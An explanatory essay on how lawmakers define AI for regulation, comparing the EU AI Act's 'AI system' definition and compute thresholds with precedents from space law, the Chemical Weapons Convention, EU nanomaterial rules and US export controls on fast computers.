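# Regulating technologies whose central concept lacks an agreed definition

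## What a legal definition has to do

A law that regulates a technology needs a scope definition, which specifies the things, people or acts the law covers. The law's duties and penalties apply only to those. For most products, drafters can borrow a meaning that engineers and traders already share. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no such shared meaning. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in 1955, and researchers have since defined it in many incompatible ways. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and the US states have still had to write laws about it. Diplomats at the United Nations have a similar problem with "autonomous weapon". Drafters have also added newer terms, such as "general-purpose model" and "frontier model", whose boundaries are no more settled.

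A legal definition of AI has to settle whether the law covers cases like the following one. A small lender keeps its loan applications in a spreadsheet. An analyst there marks a few thousand old loans as repaid or not and runs a logistic regression, a statistical method more than half a century old. The regression finds how much weight to put on income, debts and missed payments so that the weighted total best predicts repayment. The spreadsheet then applies those weights to rank new applicants.

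A logistic regression model that learns from old loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid" is arguably AI under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on the subject. The Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count learning from labelled examples, such as these loans, among the techniques that make a system AI. Yet the same guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheet software and logistic regression, the latter on the ground that it does not go beyond "basic data processing". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

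The answer matters because credit scoring is one of the purposes that make an AI system "high-risk" under the Act, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The checks the Act requires of firms deploying such systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026). Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a late dispute between Commission departments over regression had delayed the guidelines. Banks then got the exclusion they had asked for. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines left the definition unclear. By April 2026 German banks and insurers had seen signs that the Commission's AI Office might change its mind, and the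 German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) urged it not to.

### Judging a definition by its purpose

A computer scientist can work without an agreed definition of AI, because falling within a research definition creates no obligations. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) collects a dozen definitions of AI, including one in which McCarthy describes intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". That definition marks out a field of research. A statutory definition determines who must keep records, who must assess risks and who may have to pay a fine. It should therefore be judged mainly by whether it picks out the cases that the law's purpose gives a reason to cover, rather than by whether it captures the nature of intelligence.

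A scope definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that the purpose gives reason to cover. A single definition can be both. Schuett points out that a law defining AI by the ability to achieve goals would cover game-playing programs, which clearly need no regulation. Read strictly, the definition would also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals.

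Whether a definition is under-inclusive or over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose as well as the definition's wording. If the purpose is to protect loan applicants from unfair refusals, a definition that omits the lender's spreadsheet is under-inclusive, because a refusal by regression harms the applicant as much as a refusal by a neural network. If the purpose is to control systems whose workings nobody can trace, or which change their behaviour after release, a definition that includes the spreadsheet is over-inclusive. The German Banking Industry Committee argues roughly this, on the grounds that anyone can inspect the weights in a regression and that financial rules already require banks to validate and monitor such models. The committee has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is fair. The Act's stated aims range from promoting innovation to protecting fundamental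 rights, and are broad enough to support either reading of its purpose.

### Vehicles in the park

Better drafting would help with some of this, though there is a limit to how much. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car is a clear case and belongs to what Hart called the rule's core. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the idea from a real dispute of 1931, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states. (It decided that it was not.)

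Hart later called this feature of general terms their open texture. The phrase came from Friedrich Waismann, who had used it in 1945 for most empirical concepts. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) explains that nobody can describe in advance all the situations in which people will use such a term. The difficulty therefore concerns future cases as much as present vagueness. The people who wrote "vehicle" might have had a firm view on every conveyance they had seen but none on the electric scooter, because nobody had built one yet. A longer definition helps with the known cases, but its own words also have open texture.

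Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in the same year, raised a different problem. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Does the rule against vehicles in the park forbid it? Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. Schauer finds this too strong. The example is troubling only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. Words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose, which is why applying them faithfully can sometimes give a silly result.

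The memorial truck is an example of over-inclusion with hardly any vagueness. Drafters need to distinguish the two problems because precision fixes only vagueness. A ban on "self-propelled machines with four or more wheels" is more precise than a ban on vehicles, but it still covers the truck.

AI poses a further problem because Hart's account assumes that a term has a core of settled meaning. Schauer observes that specialists can supply the core for technical terms, as lawyers do for "replevin", even if nobody else knows what the word means. AI specialists have no such shared usage, and what they do agree on changes over time. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". A chess program that searches through possible moves would have been a standard example of AI in 1970, but the European Commission now uses one to illustrate software that falls outside the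 definition.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish between two kinds of legal test, rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, decides in advance what is allowed, using a criterion anyone can check. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions, states the aim and leaves the judgement for later. The fixed limit will be too high or too low on some roads and some nights. The standard fits the conditions better, but drivers may learn only afterwards, from a court, what counted as reasonable.

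President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used both a standard and a rule to define a "dual-use foundation model", and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares them. The standard covered models that perform at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical weapons. The rule, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote its own, covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer can check before training starts whether a model will exceed that number. Judging whether performance is "high" and a risk "serious" requires testing, and competent testers may disagree. But the number of operations is a measurable proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and the threshold stays the same when better methods let developers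 build equally capable models with less arithmetic.

Constitutional law limits how vague a standard can be. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court decision against statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning, and EU law similarly requires that people can know the extent of their obligations. When firms have to guess, some will comply unnecessarily, while others will miss duties they have and face the consequences later.

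Many regimes try to get both advantages by having the legislature write a general definition and an agency set the numbers. The numbers are then open to legal challenge. A US energy statute regulates "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower is not small. The department won, but under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that an agency's definition of "frontier model" would be legally safer if Congress had expressly told the agency to define the term.

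### Six ways to draw the line

AI laws and proposals draw their lines in a handful of ways, and often combine them:

- List of techniques: a system counts if its makers used a named method. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the methods in an annex.
- Use-based definition: a system counts because of the role it plays. The AI Act's list of high-risk purposes includes credit scoring.
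- Capability-based definition: a system counts because of how well it can perform stated tasks. The standard in Executive Order 14110 named automated discovery of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks.
- Compute threshold: a model counts if its training took more than a stated amount of arithmetic, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the same order.
- Size of company: the duties depend on who the developer is. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, keeps some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
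- Official designation: an authority decides that a particular model counts. The Commission can do this for general-purpose models that it judges to carry "systemic risk".

Use-based and capability-based definitions are both functional definitions, since each looks to what a thing does or can do.

### Schuett's case against the word "AI"

Schuett's paper, first posted in 2019 and revised after the Commission's 2021 proposal, sets out six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from EU and US law. The definition must not be over-inclusive, because regulation should be proportionate, or under-inclusive, because the law would then not achieve its aim. It must be precise, and people without expert knowledge should at least in principle understand it. Both requirements come from the principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes. The definition should also be practicable,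 so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. He treats these last two requirements as good legislative practice.

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Lawmakers should use a term to set a law's scope only if they can define it in a way that suits regulation, which means meeting these requirements.
2. Existing definitions of AI fail the most important ones. They cover far too much, and they are vague, often because they explain one contested word ("intelligence") by another ("goal").
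3. A better definition is unlikely to turn up. People use the word for programs that predict protein structures and for programs that fake videos, so any faithful definition will sweep together systems with very different risks.
4. Lawmakers should therefore not use "AI" to set scope.

He would instead name the technical approach, application or capability that causes the risk, preferably in combination. His example is a regulation of "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", where supervised learning means learning from labelled examples.

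"Facial recognition" and "supervised learning" need defining too, and Schuett tested these replacements against the same requirements. Below, "yes" means that a definition of that type meets the requirement. The scores are Schuett's own, and he calls them subjective.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
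| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The objection has some force, because on Schuett's own scores every replacement misses cases it should cover when used on its own, and only applications avoid covering too much. A strict reading of premise 1 would rule out his alternatives along with "AI". The replacements do score better on precision and ease of use, though some of those scores look generous. Schuett defines physical interaction as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors, and he treats this as a yes-or-no matter. A thermostat wired to a boiler seems to qualify. "Automated decision-making", which he defines as deciding without human involvement, is even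 harder to apply, because a clerk at the lender who clicks "approve" on whatever the spreadsheet ranks highest is involved in some sense.

Although every term needs defining, some are harder to define than others. Disputes about whether something is credit scoring are narrower than disputes about whether something is intelligent, and lawyers have long experience with narrow disputes. Schuett makes a similar point in reply to those who would leave the vagueness to judges because courts have coped with vague words before. He argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is among the vaguer terms. If the term were left to the courts, judges would have to solve the same problem.

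A more serious weakness is that the argument relies heavily on over-inclusion. A definition that covers too much does harm only if duties attach to everything it covers. The AI Act attaches duties to narrower categories within its definition, so the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. Schuett himself says that in the 2021 proposal the term is an "empty shell", with the substance in the annexes. The definition can still do harm, because it can exclude systems that the list of high-risk uses would otherwise cover, though it cannot add to that list. The lender's spreadsheet does just what the credit-scoring entry describes, and it escapes the duties only because the Commission does not count regression as AI. This example supports Schuett's conclusion, but it is a case of under-inclusion, which plays the smaller part in his argument.

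Waller, in *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation*, would go further and regulate activities that may harm others, whatever technology people use. A law on credit decisions would then apply whether the lender used a spreadsheet, a neural network or a clerk working by hand. This approach is attractive for lending, but less so for general-purpose models, which thousands of firms will put to uses the developer has never heard of. Schuett also thinks that applications are a less useful guide for very general systems, and that the focus may shift towards capabilities. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and some lawmakers want duties to begin earlier, so they are interested in counting the arithmetic operations used in training.

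### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The laws use this total, whereas the similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.

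For language models, engineers usually estimate the total as

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text). The six comes from simple bookkeeping. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many, so four more.

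Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is a little under two-thirds of 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ in the Biden order. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is rough, partly because some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models N should count only the parameters used. The formula also leaves out related work, such as running other models to produce training data, and a law has to state whether that work counts.

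The same formula gives about 60 million operations for training the lender's regression, with 20 weights and 100 passes through 5,000 old loans. The Biden order's threshold is more than a billion billion times higher. A law scoped by compute alone would avoid the argument over whether regression is AI, but it would not protect the loan applicants.

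## Outer space, chemical weapons, nanomaterials and fast computers

Long before the debate over neural networks, governments had to regulate things they could not agree how to define, and four of their approaches have been in use long enough to judge. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not define outer space. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons largely by what people intend to do with a chemical. EU officials chose a numerical definition of "nanomaterial", and US officials controlled exports of fast computers with a performance limit that they repeatedly had to raise.

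### Outer space without a boundary

The Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space and from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, by contrast, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land. A foreign state aircraft therefore needs permission to cross a country, while a foreign satellite does not. The air rules must stop and the space rules begin at some height, but neither treaty specifies it.

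States have never agreed on whether to set a boundary between airspace and outer space. In 1979 the Soviet Union proposed one at 100 or 110 kilometres. Supporters of a fixed height often point to the Kármán line, conventionally put at 100 kilometres, near which the air is so thin that a plane would have to fly at about orbital speed to stay up. The United States has long argued that no practical problem requires a boundary and that one set prematurely might be in the wrong place. Some lawyers prefer a functional definition, under which space law would apply, for example, to a vehicle going into orbit, whatever its height at the time.

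The argument continues in the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee. In 2025 the UN published another report from the chair of the working group on the question. Remarks at the opening of the 2026 session, transcribed in the UN's *Outer Space* (2026), listed the question among the subcommittee's "traditional issues".

The lack of a boundary has done little harm, mainly because very little stays near the disputed height. Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 kilometres and the highest balloons reach about 50. A satellite much below 150 kilometres soon falls out of orbit unless an engine keeps it up. Rockets cross the region between in minutes. In Hart's terms, hardly any cases fall in the penumbra. The treaties also attach some important duties to objects rather than heights. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does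 on the ground, wherever the fault occurred.

Leaving outer space undefined has still caused problems. In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, some 36,000 kilometres up, and argued that no valid definition of outer space ruled this out. Other states rejected the claim, which was easy to do because nobody who favours a boundary would put it anywhere near that height.

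A harder case would be a passenger rocket plane that flies from one country to another and crosses a third at 90 kilometres. A supporter of the 100-kilometre line would say it needs the third country's permission, while a functionalist might say that depends on whether the craft is more like an airliner or a spaceship. Short tourist flights already reach between 80 and just over 100 kilometres, but they take off and land in the same country. States will probably not address the question until regular traffic in that region crosses borders, or until an accident there gives two states a reason to insist on different rules. Some countries have already set a threshold in their own law. Australia's law on space launches uses 100 kilometres, which determines who needs an Australian licence but doesn't settle the international question.

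### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

A list of banned chemicals would have failed in the Chemical Weapons Convention for two reasons. First, armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, but industry now uses all three in large amounts, so including them would ban ordinary manufacturing and omitting them would permit known weapons. Second, any list would omit poisons not yet invented.

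The states negotiating the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament instead defined chemical weapons by purpose. The treaty counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, and this exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It had a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which, as the U.S. government noted in its analysis of the chemical treaty, bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

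Applying the criterion takes three steps:

1. Is the chemical toxic? The treaty covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin.
2. Does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? These include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.
3. Do the type and the amount fit that purpose? A few grams of a nerve agent fit a laboratory that tests antidotes. Five tonnes do not.

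These steps do not depend on whether a chemical has a name. The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors must check. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that a chemical intended for weapons counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

The Novichok nerve agents tested this design. Soviet chemists had developed them in secret, and the schedules did not list them when somebody used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The attack still counted as the use of a chemical weapon. When states added Novichoks to the strictest schedule in 2019, they made them subject to routine declaration and inspection, but the agents were already banned as weapons. A compute threshold or a list of AI techniques has no such general ban behind it, so the law does not apply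 to systems outside the threshold or list.

The drawback is that somebody has to prove intent. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules, and a water company may hold tonnes of it. Investigators for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The purpose was clear after the attack, but inspectors who found a cylinder in a warehouse beforehand would have learned little about its intended use. The quantity test helps because inspectors can rely partly on amounts instead of having to establish intent directly, but it helps least with chemicals that have large legitimate uses. The treaty also lets any member demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

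The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement, but the scope of that exception has been disputed. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021, over Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs is inconsistent with the exception.

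The criterion can also cover too much. When Congress put the treaty into US law, it copied the definition and applied it to individuals. Prosecutors used the statute against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who had smeared irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. The chemicals were toxic and the purpose was not peaceful, so the statute's wording covered Bond's conduct, much as the rule against vehicles covers Fuller's memorial truck. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not reach such local crimes, although three justices thought its wording plainly did.

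### Nanomaterials and the fifty per cent rule

Very small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. They have more surface for their weight, which can make them more reactive, and some can enter parts of the body that larger ones cannot. Regulators wanted manufacturers to identify such materials so that safety rules could cover them. But scientists could not provide a natural size cut-off, because properties change gradually and at sizes that vary by substance.

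In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least 50 per cent of the particles, by number, had one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The Commission acknowledged that the scientific evidence did not establish a particular share. Its scientific advisers had suggested 0.15 per cent, which the Commission thought would cover far too many ordinary materials. As a compromise, it allowed a threshold as low as 1 per cent where health, safety or environmental concerns justified one.

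Counting particles gives very different answers from weighing them. Suppose a powder consists of round grains 1,000 nanometres across, mixed with 0.1 per cent by weight of 50-nanometre grains of the same substance. Each large grain is 20 times as wide as a small one, so it weighs 20³, or 8,000, times as much, and there are about eight small grains for every large one. About 89 per cent of the particles are therefore nano-sized, which makes the powder a nanomaterial even though 99.9 per cent of its weight is not. Counting may suit a regulator concerned about what people inhale, but a powder with 49 per cent of small particles falls outside the definition, although toxicologists would not expect it to be safer than one with 51 per cent.

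Applying the definition also depends on instruments, because particles clump together and a laboratory has to measure the single grains inside the clumps. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had to write guidance with a decision tree for doing this. According to the Centre's *Two certified reference materials* (2025), laboratories gained standard samples of titanium dioxide and barium sulphate to check their results against, 14 years after the definition.

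The Commission reviewed the definition between 2013 and 2021. Nanoinitiative Bayern's *European Commission revises the definition of nanomaterials* (2022) reports that the share of particles was a particular focus. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) kept both the size range and the 50 per cent threshold. It dropped the option of a lower threshold and limited the term to solid particles, excluding droplets. It also set rules for shape. According to a summary by BfR, the German risk assessment institute, a rod or tube thinner than 1 nanometre still counts if it is longer than 100 nanometres, and a similar rule covers very thin plates. The Commission expected few materials to change status, according to CosmeticOBS's *The European Commission publishes its new recommendation on the definition of nanomaterials*.

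Numbers made the term precise, but people still disagree about which materials deserve attention. ANSES (2023), the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, called the new definition too restrictive, warned that it could weaken the protection of health and the environment, and urged the French authorities to press for a broader one. The definition is a Commission recommendation, so it binds no one until legislators write it into other laws, which they do slowly. The Joint Research Centre reported that in June 2025 several laws, including REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, still used the 2011 wording, so the old and new definitions were in use together.

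### Fast computers and a limit that kept moving

US export controls on high-performance computers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds in AI law. Weapons designers use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, and oil companies and weather forecasters use the same machines. Officials could not tell military computers from civilian ones by looking at them, so they used speed as a proxy for military value and required a licence to export any computer above a stated speed to countries of concern.

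The first unit, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), was a poor measure almost from the start. *Export Controls* (1998), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, cautioned that MTOPS indicated a machine's raw performance in principle but not how fast it would run any given application. By the early 2000s, the unit made cheap machines look too much like expensive ones. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, attributed this to short, simple operations. Ordinary chips had become very good at these, and counting them could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by as much as a factor of two.

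In 2006 the bureau changed to "adjusted peak performance", in weighted teraflops. A teraflop here is a trillion FLOP per second. The calculation is

APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + ...

where each R is the peak speed of one processor in teraflops, counting only high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, and each w is a weight. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suited some military simulations, get a weight of 0.9. Other processors get 0.3, which the bureau called a rough approximation. Under the limit of 0.75 set that year, a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops without a licence, while a vector machine could reach only about 0.83.

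Most later changes began in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export lists, and the bureau wrote them into US rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), prepared for Congress, gives the earlier limits. Later ones appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's record of changes and in three documents from the bureau: *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), *Federal Register Notices 2017* (2017) and *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). From 1996 onward, the table shows the limit for countries such as China and Russia.

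| Date | Licence needed above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military users) | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| 1999 to early 2000 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military users) | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users, up from 20,000 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
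| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2013 | 8.0, up from 3.0 (Wassenaar list) | Wassenaar Arrangement |
| September 2016 | 12.5 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| September 2017 | 16 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Between 2017 and 2023 | 29 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
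| March 2023 | 70 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The limit in MTOPS rose almost a thousandfold in a decade. It had to rise a long way because ordinary computers had become so fast. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Under the 1996 military limit, an office PC would have counted as a strategic good. In a defence act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required the president to justify each increase by reporting what foreign suppliers could offer, what military uses the newly freed computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

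GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), lacked evidence for its conclusion that governments could no longer control such machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covered the increase announced that July and, in its subtitle, described the legal reporting requirements as "not fully addressed". GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified too.

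The jump to 190,000 MTOPS received the closest examination. The administration had told Congress that servers of that speed, with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, would be widely available by early 2002, and had named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found only one making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Defence officials admitted that the number was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on a list of military uses. Yet computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the US military's own computing needs.

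Commerce disputed these findings and said its review had been thorough. The State Department conceded some gaps but argued that controls no longer worked because a buyer could link many small computers into a fast one. GAO replied by citing a 2001 Defense Department analysis that had concluded such clusters were not equivalent to a single fast machine. Other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that they agreed to 190,000 that December, so the American limit became the international one even though its justification was disputed.

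The dispute continued under the new unit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that auditors could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other limits they considered, because nobody had documented the steps. Of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need neither a licence nor conditions under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers became obsolete within three to six years. GAO responded that computers too old for the Defense Department might still be very useful to others.

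Much of this dispute is about the limit's purpose. If it was to stop particular military uses, the limit should have stayed near the speed those uses require, since a simulation that needs 10,000 MTOPS needs no more when desktops improve. In 2001 a US nuclear security agency concluded that computers of about that speed would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers. If the purpose was to preserve an American lead, the limit should move with the market. By 2023 the bureau had clearly adopted this second view. It expected the increase to 70 to leave licence applications unchanged, because the increase was "keeping pace with advancements", and to allow for a few years' growth before the next increase. Moving the limit with the market is workable, but it would no longer deny anyone a fixed capability.

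### What each approach needs

Leaving a term undefined works when few cases are doubtful and nobody is penalised for guessing wrong, as has been true in space law. In AI law, doubtful cases are common because techniques such as the lender's regression are among the most widely used in business, and the lender needs to know whether its regression counts as AI before it risks a fine. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons have somewhat more room to postpone a definition, though weapons already in service are close to the boundary of any definition they might adopt.

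A purpose test works only if inspectors can find evidence of purpose before harm occurs. A chemical weapons programme leaves some evidence because it needs unusual substances or unusual amounts. Software leaves much less, because models are so easy to copy that the number of copies reveals little about intent. Like Waller's proposal to regulate activities, a purpose test suits credit scoring better than general-purpose models.

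A numerical definition mainly needs a measurement that different laboratories can repeat and some reason to think the number follows the risk. For the nanomaterial definition, repeatable measurements were slow to develop, and the reason to think the number followed the risk was never fully adequate. Other laws also had to be updated promptly after each revision of the definition, and they were not.

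An official needs the authority to raise a performance limit and to replace the unit it is measured in, as well as information that does not come only from the companies asking for the increase. In 2002 Commerce told GAO that eliminating MTOPS would require a change in the statute. Exporters kept using the measure for another four years, even though both government and industry had stopped believing in it.

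## "AI system" in the EU AI Act

The term "AI system" sets the scope of most of the AI Act, and the EU's lawmakers took more than two and a half years to agree on its definition. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first definition in April 2021. The Council, where national governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each wrote their own, and the three institutions reached a compromise in December 2023. All three drew on the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD had defined the term in 2019 for a recommendation to governments, not for deciding who should be fined.

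Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, follows the definition through these versions. The table shows the main words that changed.

| Version | Thing covered | What sets it apart from other software | Objectives | Is "content" an output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "machine-based system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "human-defined" | No |
| Commission, April 2021 | "software" | Techniques listed in Annex I | "human-defined" | Yes |
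| Council, November 2022 | "system" | Infers how to reach objectives, using either of two families of technique | No longer "human-defined" | Yes |
| Parliament, June 2023 | "machine-based system" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "explicit or implicit" | Only in a recital |
| OECD, November 2023 | "machine-based system" | "infers, from the input it receives" | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| Final Act | "machine-based system" | Inference, with some autonomy | "explicit or implicit" | Yes |

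### Annex I and ordinary statistics

Under the Commission's proposal, software was an AI system if its makers had used "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" and it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The annex had three entries. Entry (a) was machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. Entry (b) was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. Entry (c) was "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation methods". (Bayesian estimation means revising a probability as evidence comes in.)

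Entry (c) caused most of the problems. Suppose a shop's software averages weekly milk sales over the last eight weeks and orders that amount for next week. The software would have counted as an AI system, because averaging is a statistical approach, the forecast is a prediction, a person chose the objective, and the order changes what is on the shelves. The Commission had meant to exclude conventional software, but Trincado Castán reports the complaint that entry (c) would cover virtually any program, present or future.

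Businesses mostly wanted a narrower definition. Intel, IBM and the trade association DigitalEurope all told the Commission that it covered too much. Businesses could cite the cost of compliance, which one set of estimates put at €5,000 to €400,000, though other researchers disputed the figures. The proposal also allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Others, including AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, thought the definition was too narrow. Those who favoured a broad definition argued that software can threaten people's rights in the same way whether or not engineers would call it AI, so the law should regulate uses regardless of technique. Some academics suggested renaming the law the "Software Act". Such a law would be close to Waller's proposal to regulate activities, except that it would still leave out the clerk working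 by hand.

Supporters of a narrow definition disagreed about expert systems. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee recommended dropping them and keeping machine learning, arguing that untraceable and unpredictable systems come from learning, not from human-written rules. The committee's own wording also included "optimization approaches", which is a large category. One research group replied that expert systems can be dangerous because their plausible explanations may lead users to follow bad advice.

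Any closed list also gives developers a reason to switch to a technique that is not on it. The Commission therefore sought the power to add techniques with similar characteristics as technology changed. Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, accepts that this made the law more "future proof", but objects that the Commission could have changed the law's scope without new legislation. Companies would have had less certainty as a result. US officials had used a similar power to raise the speed limit for exported computers, and judgments of the results depended heavily on who was making them.

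### How "infers" got into the text

The Council's version of 25 November 2022 deleted the annex and instead required that a system "infers how to achieve a given set of objectives" using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, the first two entries in the old annex. According to Boone, the stated aim was to distinguish AI from "more classical software systems". The Council also added a recital that excluded systems that only carry out rules written by people. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but do not bind them.

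The Council's text still covered methods from entry (c), however. Two further recitals explained what the Council meant by its two families of technique, and Trincado Castán points out that they mentioned logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search methods. The text meant to narrow the definition therefore expressly included the method in the lender's spreadsheet. The Council also did not explain what "infers" meant, although the definition now relied on that word to separate AI from everything else.

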